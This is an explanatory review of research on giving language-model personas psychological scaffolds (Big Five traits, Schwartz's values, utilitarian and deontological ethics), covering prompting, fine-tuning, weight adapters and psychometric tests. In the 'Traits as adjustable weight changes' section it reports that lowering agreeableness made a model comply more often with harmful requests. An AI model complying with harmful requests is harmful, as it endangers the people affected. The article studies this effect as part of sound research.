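# Big Five traits, Schwartz's values and utilitarian or deontological ethics as frameworks for AI personas

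## What is a psychological scaffold for an AI persona?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Users can instruct it, and developers can train it, to write as a particular person or character, which researchers call a persona. Personas stand in for respondents when researchers design a survey, populate simulated communities, and help to predict what a given user will like. The simplest personas list only demographic facts such as age, education and occupation. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* that these often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. One remedy is to base the description of the person on a theory of personality, values or morality. A theory used this way is a psychological scaffold. It supplies the categories for the description, which determine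 which facts about the person are included.

Personality psychology offers the Big Five, a set of broad traits on which people differ. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten goals that matter more to some people than to others. Moral philosophy distinguishes utilitarian judgement, which goes by the best total outcome for everyone affected, from deontological judgement, which goes by duties and prohibitions whatever the total outcome. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, January 2026) proposes comparing and combining these three scaffolds, partly to find out whether personas respond to deeper motives or mostly reproduce surface cues.

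A word like "conscientious" may work only as a surface cue, or it may give the persona a motivational structure, meaning a pattern of goals, priorities and trade-offs that would explain its choices across situations. A model has processed a lot of text in which conscientious people keep lists and arrive early, so it can write about those habits while its choices show nothing of a conscientious person's priorities. Neither reading requires the model to feel or want anything. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of work that applies psychological tests to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "personality" and similar terms only for systematic patterns in a model's responses. They regard it as an open debate whether the tests capture meaningful patterns of that kind or sophisticated mimicry.

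### How a theory gets into a model

A scaffold is usually given to a model through its prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, started from a list of 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had tied to the Big Five. "Silent" and "talkative", for example, mark low and high extraversion. A trained psychometrician filled gaps in the list, bringing it to 104 trait adjectives, and the resulting prompts could set a single trait at up to nine levels. A prompt can also include numerical scores, as when Garzon-Vico and colleagues wrote each executive's moral scores, from 0 to 10, into the instructions the model received before any question.

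Joshi and colleagues took a less direct route. They started from opinions that a real person had already given and asked a model why someone might hold them. For each opinion *j*, the model wrote a reason

$$r_\psi = LM(j, Q, \psi)$$

where *Q* is what is already known about the person and *ψ* is an instruction to reason with a particular theory. The opinions and the reasons then went into the prompt together, and a model used them to predict the person's answers to new questions. In the main experiments each persona had eight known opinions.

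In one of their cases, a man had said that he was somewhat dissatisfied with his job. Using the Big Five, GPT-4 attributed this to unsatisfied extraversion, frustrated conscientiousness and a neurotic habit of magnifying problems. Using Schwartz's values, it attributed the same answer to a thwarted wish for achievement and self-direction. Both explanations sound plausible, but nobody had measured the man's extraversion, and being an introvert worn out by meetings would explain his answer equally well. Joshi and colleagues say that such reasons may not be the person's true ones. Generated reasons can still improve predictions, but they are weak evidence about motives.

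Training can give a model a persona without a persona prompt. Developers first train the model to predict text from a huge general collection, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set. If that set consists of dialogues or questionnaire answers in the voice of very agreeable people, the pattern is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and persists across conversations.

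Finally, researchers can change weights or activations directly. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each text. Researchers commonly record them for passages that strongly display a trait and for passages that display its opposite, subtract one average from the other, and add some multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. The prompt then contains no trait adjective for the model to echo, but the difference may still encode little more than vocabulary if the two sets of passages differed mainly in vocabulary.

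### The Big Five

The Big Five traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers derived them from adjectives that describe people. The lexical hypothesis holds that languages have adjectives for the important differences between people, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, sorts those adjectives into five groups. Because the traits come from words, they are easy to apply to a language model, but also unusually open to the objection that the model is only matching words.

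In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John treat the traits as summaries of how people differ in patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving. A high conscientiousness score indicates that someone tends to be organised, productive and responsible, but not what goals they pursue.

Soto and John's questionnaire, the BFI-2, has 60 short items and divides the five traits into 15 narrower ones, called facets. It keeps the short-phrase style of the original inventory, which had items like "Is outgoing, sociable". Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness" because non-psychologists tended to misread the old labels. Facets are useful because a broad trait such as conscientiousness predicts many things roughly, while a narrow one such as organisation predicts a few closely related things well. Someone writing a persona also has to choose between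 broad and narrow traits, and "very conscientious" leaves a good deal for the model to fill in.

Soto and John also guarded against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Each scale has equal numbers of items that count towards and against the trait, so a person or persona that agrees with everything scores in the middle. On an unbalanced scale, such a persona could appear to have a strong personality.

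The other common instrument is the IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to a commercial questionnaire. The long version has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and scores 30 facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut it to 120 items. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) used the short version to test language models. Its prompts presented one statement at a time, such as "I believe that I am better than others", and asked for a single number, with 1 for strong disagreement. A second version of the prompt also told the model to answer as if it were a person. The result is a self-report, because the persona rates statements about itself.

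### Schwartz's values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten values and derives them from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and what groups need to survive.

| Higher-order group | Value | What the person is after |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
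| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty and challenge |
| Shared between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking expectations |
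| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping to inherited customs and ideas |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The order matters because the values form a circle, so the last, universalism, sits next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while acting on one value tends to obstruct those on the opposite side. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need it. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) uses that version to classify social media posts and compares the circle to the colour wheel, where the boundaries between neighbours are drawn partly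 for convenience.

This theory characterises a person by how they rank the ten values. Most people rate most of the values as at least mildly important, so a persona whose prompt makes all ten "very important" has hardly any profile.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the ranking indirectly, without telling respondents that it is about values. It gives 40 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait of self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Schwartz also warns against confusing values with traits that share a name. A person can value creativity without being creative, or behave obediently without valuing obedience. This matters for persona research because a prompt that says "creative" could mean either the trait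 or the value. The distinction also matters in people. In a study of some 2,800 Italian voters, values explained almost three times as much of the variation in how they voted in 2001 as the Big Five did.

### Utilitarian and deontological judgement

Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about what makes an act right. Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more well-being, because they violate a right, break a promise or use a person as a tool.

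Psychologists have mostly studied the contrast between utilitarian and deontological ethics using sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether one person may be harmed to save several. In the best-known case, five people will die unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge. Researchers usually classify pushing as utilitarian and refusing as deontological. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave language models both personal dilemmas like this one, where the harm is direct, and impersonal ones, where someone flips a switch.

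These answers don't reliably show a moral outlook, because a refusal to push may come from respect for a rule or from a preference for doing nothing. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore also used a questionnaire that separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and preference for inaction.

The deeper problem is that willingness to push in the footbridge case measures only acceptance of harm, which is one part of utilitarianism. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) note that people who accept the sacrifice score higher on psychopathy, though utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone. They explain this by separating two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. It permits harming an innocent person for a greater good, which they call instrumental harm, and it demands equal concern for strangers and one's own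 family, which they call impartial beneficence.

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure support for both instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. They wrote 94 statements, had eleven moral philosophers of differing views review them, tested 77 on 960 people online, and kept nine. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Four items concern instrumental harm, including whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would help to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Five concern impartial beneficence, including whether people ought to feel obliged to give a spare kidney to someone who needs it. In the general public, the two sets of answers were independent. People with more empathic concern tended to support impartial beneficence more and instrumental harm less. The two attitudes were closely associated only among moral philosophers.

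So a prompt that just says "utilitarian" could mean either a cold persona or a saintly one. "Deontological" is even vaguer as a measured quantity, because a low score on the Oxford scale shows only distance from utilitarianism. Kantians, libertarians and religious traditionalists can all score low for very different reasons.

Moral Foundations Theory, the scaffold that Garzon-Vico and colleagues used for their executives, sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In its 30-item questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to judging right and wrong, then how far they agree with a series of moral statements. Each foundation gets a score from 0 to 30. Like Schwartz's theory, it describes how much weight a person gives to each item on a list, but the items are moral concerns and aren't arranged in a circle that shows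 which ones conflict. Unlike utilitarian or deontological ethics, it has no rule for deciding what to do when concerns conflict. A strict utilitarian would give authority and purity no weight of their own, but someone who gives them great weight might still break a rule of loyalty to prevent a disaster.

### One manager, three descriptions

Traits describe how a person usually behaves, values describe what the person is trying to get, and an ethical theory describes what would make an act right. To see why the difference matters, suppose a manager runs a team of nine. Head office has cut her budget, and the team will lose its main project within the year unless she dismisses one employee, a competent man whose work the others could absorb.

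A Big Five description of her might read: "You are extremely organised, dutiful and thorough, fairly warm, and calm under pressure." This predicts a good deal about how she proceeds. She will check the figures twice, and if she decides to dismiss the man, she will prepare for the meeting and tell him in person without losing her composure. It is much less clear whether she will dismiss him, because a dutiful manager has duties to both head office and her staff, and her warmth is a motive both for sparing him and for protecting the eight others. Lower agreeableness would probably make dismissal somewhat more likely, but the trait provides no reason for it.

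A Schwartz persona for her might read: "Looking after the people close to you matters most to you, and a stable workplace comes next. Rank and personal success matter little." This ranking predicts that she will look for a way to keep everyone, and will offer her own bonus or title before his job. If power and achievement ranked highest instead, she would treat the same budget as a matter of her standing and accept the loss of one employee. But if she finds no alternative, the original profile is not much help. Benevolence covers the man and his eight colleagues alike. Security may tip the balance towards saving the team, but nothing in the profile settles whether she may treat him this way.

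A deontological description of her might read: "You hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to better results. You keep promises and do not deceive." Her decision then depends on facts that the other descriptions do not address. If she told the man in spring that his job was safe, she should refuse to dismiss him and accept the loss of the project. If she made no promise, and can give him proper notice and the true reason, no prohibition clearly applies and she may let him go. She should not invent a misconduct charge to avoid paying severance. The description does not specify whether she is kind about it or how strong her duties are. Kahane and colleagues point out that many non-utilitarians will break a rule when the consequences of keeping it are bad enough.

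A utilitarian version of her would add up the welfare of all nine people and of anyone else affected. If another department would do more good with the money, she should let the whole team go. A persona that dismisses the man "for the good of the team" without considering anyone outside it accepts instrumental harm but shows no impartial concern.

These managers could all dismiss him, so one decision, even with a fluent explanation, is very weak evidence of which description, if any, influenced it.

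### Telling motives from vocabulary

Four tests help to separate a motivational structure from surface cues. The first is whether the profile carries over to behaviour that the prompt does not name. Many checks on personas do not test this. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) used Serapio-García and colleagues' list of adjectives, which maps onto the facets of the IPIP-NEO questionnaire, and then validated the personas with the same questionnaire. A prompt that failed such a check would be useless, but passing it may show only that the model connects "talkative" with statements about talking. A more informative test would give a persona described as an organised manager an inbox with a forgotten deadline buried in it and see whether the persona finds it.

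Personas have to be judged against human data, because people apply their attitudes less consistently across issues than theories would suggest. In earlier work that Kahane and colleagues cite, willingness to sacrifice one person for several was not associated with approval of lies that serve the greater good. A "utilitarian" persona that always endorsed both would therefore represent most people poorly, even though it followed the textbook theory.

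The next test is whether opposed motives trade off. Schwartz describes a laboratory game that tested this in people. Ninety people in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. To cooperate, they had to give up a little of their own possible gain so that the other person received the maximum. Among those who ranked benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. The rate was between 35% and 43% in each of the other three groups, including the people who ranked both values high, so valuing benevolence did not lead most people to cooperate if they also valued power.

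This implies that if a persona's prompt specifies strong benevolence, raising power while leaving benevolence unchanged should reduce cooperation. A model that merely echoes the word "benevolence" would not be expected to change its choice. A stricter test uses the whole circle of values. In Schwartz's game, the correlation with cooperation was highest for benevolence (.38), lowest for power (−.37), and for the other values it mostly declined in order around the circle between them. A persona's choices should produce roughly that order even for values its prompt leaves out. For an ethical persona, the equivalent test is to raise the number of people saved, or the seriousness of the broken promise, and see where the decision changes. The Big Five fit this test less well because the theory does not say that any two traits are opposed. Researchers can only build situations in which traits happen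 to favor different choices, such as whether to report a friend's mistake.

The effect should also survive rewording and disguised questions. Ye and colleagues stress that models' answers shift with the wording and context of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable trait. The published questionnaires may also have been in a model's training data, so it may be able to reproduce the expected answers. Testers can address these problems by describing the manager's goals without the theory's terms, moving the decision from an office to a hospital ward, and reversing the direction of some questions. A persona's answer about which principle it holds is weak evidence in any case. Kahane and colleagues observe that people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract tend not to reject the opposing deontological ones, and that their judgements of concrete cases are often based on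 something else.

Lastly, a scaffold should leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. A deontological manager ought to add up the budget as accurately as a utilitarian one. This is a concern because the 2025 study of personality shaping found that personality prompts also alter a model's capabilities and safety. Deciding what counts as unrelated takes care, however. In people, low agreeableness is strongly correlated with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so a persona with low agreeableness should score higher on a questionnaire for those traits. Careless arithmetic from a persona low in conscientiousness is harder to classify, because it could be faithful acting or the prompt could have made the model worse at arithmetic. Comparing the persona's arithmetic with that of people who have the same low score would help to distinguish the two.

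## What does a Big Five profile change in a model's behaviour?

A Big Five profile reliably changes how a model answers a personality questionnaire and how its prose sounds. It also changes some of the model's decisions, but less consistently. Those effects depend on the situation and on whether the profile is written in the prompt or trained into the model's weights.

### Turning a trait level into a prompt

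*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* uses prompts made of trait adjectives, with qualifiers that set the strength of the trait, so "a bit talkative" is a weaker instruction than "extremely talkative". There are nine levels, four on each side of a neutral one. Each prompt combines the adjectives with a short biography on an unrelated subject, such as remodelling homes, followed by a single questionnaire item and its answer scale. The biographies make the personas differ from one another.

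Serapio-García and colleagues recorded whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write out an answer. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each model completed the 300-item IPIP-NEO 2,250 times, once for every combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies.

In eleven of twelve models, the prompted level and the measured score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The models differed much more in range, the gap between the median scores at the lowest and highest prompted levels. On a scale from 1 to 5, this gap can be at most 4 points. It was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. Some small models' scores therefore followed roughly the right order but covered half of the scale or less.

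Prompts that targeted one trait mostly left the others unchanged. In one mid-sized model, median openness stayed near 3 when the prompts targeted other traits, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more. Setting all five traits at once is harder. When the prompt set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt pushed all five traits to extremes, the score ranged only from 2.88 to 3.52. The largest models did better, but this is still a limitation, because every person has a level on all five traits.

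A questionnaire shares much of its vocabulary with the prompt, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four large models write social media posts, then used a separate tool to estimate personality from the text. The estimates and the prompted trait levels had correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. Flan-PaLM 540B personas with extreme neuroticism often used words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", while very emotionally stable ones used "happy" and "relaxing".

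Questionnaire scores also predicted the personality visible in the posts better than they do for people, with an average correlation of 0.67 against 0.38. Serapio-García and colleagues treat this as evidence for the method. It may also be a sign that the personas are caricatures. People mostly post about whatever happened to them that week, but a persona made of one trait and a few lines of biography has little to write about except the trait.

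### Training on dialogue

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because language models do not go to parties, and because such descriptions often come from the same questionnaires that researchers then use to test the models. They instead trained models on examples of how people with a given trait write.

They started from 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had Big Five scores, and fine-tuned five small "expert" models on them, one per trait. They then took 10,000 everyday scenes from an existing collection of dialogues. In each scene one speaker's line stayed as it was, and a general model wrote the reply with an expert's help. At each step *t*, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score. The method adds the two models' scores together:

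$$z_t^{\text{combined}} = z_t^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_t^{\text{expert}}$$

The number γ sets how strongly the expert influences the reply. If a friend proposes getting snacks, the high-openness reply is enthusiastic, and the low-openness reply asks to stick to the plan. Generating one high and one low reply per trait for each scene produced 100,000 short dialogues.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-3 on these dialogues. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the replies. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs in which the high-openness reply is preferred and the low-openness reply is rejected, or the reverse. The trained models still received the trait's name and level in their prompts, so the study compares prompting alone with prompting plus training.

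Training changed questionnaire scores little beyond what prompting had achieved. With a prompt alone, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.9 on the IPIP-NEO for high trait levels and 1.4 for low ones. With either kind of training, it averaged 4.9 and 1.2. Li and colleagues correctly describe the trained traits as more pronounced, but the prompt had already brought the scores close to the ends of the scale. The better argument for training is that it brought the correlations between traits closer to those in human data, especially after supervised fine-tuning. People's traits are partly correlated, and a simulated population should reproduce that.

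The two methods differed far more in their side effects on reasoning. These are the 70-billion-parameter model's average scores on two sets of mathematics problems. Without any persona, it scored 59.8.

| Trait in the persona | Prompt only, high | Prompt only, low | Supervised fine-tuning, high | Supervised fine-tuning, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.6 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 59.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 53.2 | 32.1 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
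| Extraversion | 56.6 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 55.1 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| Neuroticism | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 65.3 |

Li and colleagues report that, across all their reasoning tests, high conscientiousness and agreeableness generally went with better results, as did low extraversion and neuroticism. They point to similar patterns in psychological research on people, but they compare only the direction of the effects, and the sizes look too large. It would be very surprising if anxious people solved fewer than half as many of these problems as calm people. The prompted model is probably acting out a stereotype of an anxious person who panics when given a maths problem. Introverts are not known for being bad at mathematics, yet the prompt for low extraversion nearly halved the score.

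Supervised fine-tuning mostly avoided this, perhaps because the small talk used for training contains no failed arithmetic. Preference optimisation did not always avoid it, and the model with high neuroticism scored only 22.1. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the average over all the reasoning tests from 54.5 to about 60. The average rose at both the high and the low level of every trait, so personality cannot explain the gain. Most of the gain came from commonsense questions, and the cause is more likely something about the training data or its format.

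### Traits as adjustable weight changes

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) also trained traits into models, but stored each one separately in low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of changes to a model's weights that leave the original weights intact. They trained one adapter to raise each trait and another to lower it. A larger model wrote pairs of replies, one that fitted a written description of the trait and one that did not. The smaller model learned from those pairs and then from text it wrote about its own character.

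If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ*W*ᵢ for the change that belongs to trait *i*, the persona's weights are

$$W' = W + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Delta W_i$$

Doubling a trait's multiplier α strengthens the trait, and a negative value reverses it. In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the target trait mostly rose steadily with its multiplier, and the effects of adapters for different traits roughly added up. Moderate multipliers preserved performance on standard capability tests. In an 8-billion-parameter model that combined five adapters, performance losses became much more likely once the multipliers summed to more than about 2.

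An adapter's effect may also last longer than a prompt's. In 15-turn conversations, a prompt that lowered openness gradually lost its effect, while the adapter's effect persisted.

Some effects of changing a trait go beyond the model's wording. Lowering agreeableness in the 8-billion-parameter model made it comply more often with harmful requests. The training description of agreeableness covered both compliance and altruism, so a model that had learned only to be less compliant should have refused more often. The drop in altruism apparently had a larger effect here than the drop in compliance.

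A control adapter, whose description called for no change to any of the five traits, changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it had not made almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Some of the apparent effect of a trait must therefore come from the training procedure. A similar control would have made Li and colleagues' unexplained gain on commonsense questions easier to interpret.

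### The same persona in different situations

People show their traits more in some situations than in others. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents a high or low level of one trait and placed them in four conversations with a neutral partner. One was an ice-breaker with three casual questions. Another was a dispute in which the agent, as a buyer, wanted a refund and the seller wanted a bad review removed. The third was a rescue task in which the two agents had to agree on the order in which to save five artworks from a fire. The last called for sympathy with someone in distress.

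A classifier given only the agents' words distinguished high from low trait levels best in the ice-breaker, and less well in the dispute and the rescue task. A language model that was also given the situation rated the differences as clear in the ice-breaker and the rescue task, and weaker in the dispute and the sympathetic conversation. The two measures gave different results for the rescue task, but on both, traits showed less clearly when the agents were arguing over money.

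The outcome of the dispute still depended on the traits. Agreeable buyers had given up over 40% of the refund by the last turns, while disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. For agreeableness, this is weak evidence of a motive, because the prompt for high agreeableness contained the word "cooperative" and the prompt for low agreeableness contained "argumentative" and "hostile".

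Neuroticism is more interesting because words like "anxious" and "moody" do not specify whether to hold out or give way. Neurotic agents barely conceded in the dispute, yet they reached agreement in 90% of the rescue tasks, against 30% for calm agents. Every agreement rate Han and colleagues report is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. That is too few to give much support to any explanation of the difference, such as that an insecure person resists an opponent but gives in to a teammate.

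Han and colleagues see these shifts as the kind of flexibility that people have. They draw on Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is the average of many momentary states that vary with a person's goals and circumstances. An extravert who turns businesslike in a dispute is believable, but almost any weakening of a trait could count as flexibility on this view. To distinguish flexibility from a prompt losing its effect, we would need to know how much people with the same traits change across the same four situations, and the study has no human conversations for comparison.

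The role a model is given can affect the personality it shows as much as the trait it is given. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. They varied the trait, the role (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and the style (emotional, rational or unspecified). Another language model then rated the personality that came across. They measured effect size with ω², which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explains.

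The trait prompt explained 93% of the variation in neuroticism when only trait and role varied. For openness, the role explained 42% and the trait prompt 25%, and personas came across as less open when selling than when chatting. Most personas except the neurotic ones sounded much alike when selling electronics.

Style had an even larger effect on some traits. Among chat partners, it explained 64% of the variation in perceived conscientiousness, while the trait prompt explained less than 7%. An instruction to be rational made an agent seem conscientious without any mention of the trait. The trait prompt probably had little effect because GPT-5.2 already sounds conscientious by default and the study used only high levels of the trait. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that such ratings measure character, because an agent can sound calm and logical without doing its work carefully.

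### Moral judgements

Personality also influences whom a persona blames. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had four language models judge 131 contested disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models acted as 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and Big Five personality, and rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

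Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Personas high in openness or agreeableness blamed the narrator less, and conscientious ones blamed the narrator more. When personas that disagreed went on to debate for up to five rounds, open, agreeable and conscientious ones reached agreement more often. Personas low in openness or agreeableness were more likely to end up with their original view.

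This is better evidence of carry-over than the refund dispute, because a prompt for high conscientiousness does not mention blame. Liu and colleagues link the harsher judgements to research finding that conscientious people are more inclined to judge by rules. In their own data, conscientious personas also gave more weight to authority and loyalty. But a model could produce the same result by drawing on the stereotype of a strict, orderly person, and blaming someone more is different from applying a rule consistently.

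The ratings also depend on the order of the two options, which should not matter. When Liu and colleagues swapped them, LLaMA-4-Maverick's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, from blaming the narrator to neutral, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2.72 to 2.59. A fourth model, Qwen3, often blamed the other party where the rest blamed the narrator. Traits can shift a model's moral judgements, but models already differ in their judgements without them.

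### The case for the Big Five

The Big Five's great advantage is that researchers can measure its traits. They can set a trait to a chosen level, check the result with a questionnaire that psychologists have tested on people, and compare it with human scores. Scores from different questionnaires also agree in large models trained to follow instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between the IPIP-NEO and the older Big Five Inventory in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. The correlation was about zero in LLaMA 2 models without that training.

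The scores relate to other psychological measures much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, personas that scored higher on conscientiousness also gave more importance to achievement (a correlation of 0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59), three of Schwartz's values that conscientious people also tend to hold. These correlations are between questionnaire answers, so they may show only that the model reproduces which answers usually go together. But the effects on posts and conversations are large enough for a separate program to detect, and *Persona Cartography* found that they can be scaled and combined. These effects may be enough for designers of game characters or simulated customers whose manner matters more than their choices.

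### Are these the right dimensions for a model?

The Big Five come from the words people use to describe one another, and language models may differ in other ways. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for those differences in records of agents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for instance by running commands or searching for information. They collected 345,667 records from 80 models and analysed a sample of 27,803.

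The study measured 318 features of each record. Some described actions, such as how often planning followed a check of the results, and others counted kinds of words. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, the study kept only features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished one model from another. Factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, reduced the remaining 79 features to six factors.

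| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Nearest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Conscientiousness |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Conscientiousness |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | None |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Agreeableness |
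| Energetic | Narrates its checking, with positive interjections | Extraversion |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | None |

The models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire hardly predicted these factors. Self-reported extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at 0.07, and conscientiousness with planfulness at 0.12. Agreeableness correlated with the responsible factor at −0.20, the opposite of the expected direction. Zhao and colleagues note that people's self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30. Earlier studies had found a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour in purpose-built experiments, but this one used work that agents had done for other reasons.

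The study compared models in their default state, without giving them personas. The dimensions on which GPT-5.5 differs from Claude need not be the ones that matter when a model portrays different people. If the purpose is to simulate people, the dimensions on which people differ seem the natural place to start. However, this defence of the Big Five gives up the idea that a Big Five score describes the model itself.

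A defender of the Big Five could also argue that the fault may lie in the questionnaire and not in the traits, since four of the six factors have a rough Big Five counterpart and a default model has little basis for rating how outgoing it is. The correlations are also imprecise. The reported significance levels imply a sample of about 65 models, which is small enough that a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one as high as the 0.30 found in humans. This imprecision could explain the result for planfulness but not the one for agreeableness, which is too far in the wrong direction. The match between factors and traits is also loose, because a model that often writes "please" may not be agreeable in any deeper sense.

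No rival set of dimensions is well established either. Baines and colleagues derived four factors from 2,500 conversations with one model: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These differ from the Big Five and don't match the six factors from agents' work very well. Baines and colleagues looked at variation within a single model, while the six factors describe differences between models. Still, the results suggest that the dimensions depend heavily on which behaviour researchers sample and which features they count.

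One experiment could combine the two approaches. Researchers could give the same model high and low levels of conscientiousness and set it the same coding tasks. If the profile changes behaviour, the planful and deliberate factors should rise with the trait. If only the model's self-description changed, the profile would mostly have given it words to describe itself.

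## What does a profile built on Schwartz's values change?

Naming one of Schwartz's ten values in the prompt also changes the persona's questionnaire answers about the other nine, mostly in the directions his circular arrangement of the values predicts, so the model does more than repeat its instructions. There is less evidence about the persona's choices, because most of the "behaviour" in these studies is more questionnaire answers.

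An early study, *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023), condensed the value profiles of 54,763 Europeans into 128 typical ones and fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, for each. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the fine-tuned models had an average squared error of 0.034 from their target profiles, compared with 0.146 for ChatGPT with the profile in its prompt. They also predicted survey opinions better than prompted models did. However, one part of the training closely resembled the questionnaire, asking the model how much an argument was "like me". Without that part, the error was 0.182, barely better than the 0.189 for LLaMA-7B when it was only prompted. Later studies have mostly used prompts.

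### Ten single-minded personas

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave each persona one dominant value. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and continues with Schwartz's definition, which includes status, prestige and control over people and resources. The other nine prompts follow the same pattern. Yehudai and colleagues ran seven models, repeated each prompt 100 times with some randomness in the answers, and asked over five million questions.

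The first test used yes-or-no questions about politics, ethics, religion and personality. Personas with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed with conservative political views more than the other personas did, which matches the pattern in people. This match is less impressive because the prompts contain political language. The definition of universalism mentions social justice and environmental protection, and the definition of security mentions national security and social order.

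A persona with a single value can't be compared directly with a human sample, in which people's priorities differ. Yehudai and colleagues therefore mixed the personas into simulated populations. They used earlier research that found up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and tried several ways of representing that group. The middle column below shows how to calculate the weight of a value that 6% of people put first.

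| Mixture | Weight of that value | Average structure score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all ten values get the same weight | 10% | 79.4 |
| Human proportions, leaving out people without a dominant value | 12.8% | 80.9 |
| Human proportions, with the 53% shared equally among the ten values | 11.3% | 81.8 |
| Human proportions, with the model answering without a value prompt for the 53% | 6% | 82.8 |
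| Model-specific: more weight for values on which the model looks most human | Varies by model | 78.8 |

### How the two scores work

The structure score in the table measures whether the ten values relate to one another as they do in people. Yehudai and colleagues first calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the simulated population. A technique called multidimensional scaling then turned those correlations into a flat map, on which values that rise and fall together lie close to each other. Human data produce roughly Schwartz's circle. Finally, they shifted, rotated and resized the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. If *d* is the remaining mismatch, between 0 and 1, the score is

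$$S_V = 1 - d$$

which they report out of 100. A random map would also score above zero, since rotating and resizing always finds some overlap. A high score is still informative, because the power prompt describes only power, and the model has to work out how such a person would rate the other nine values.

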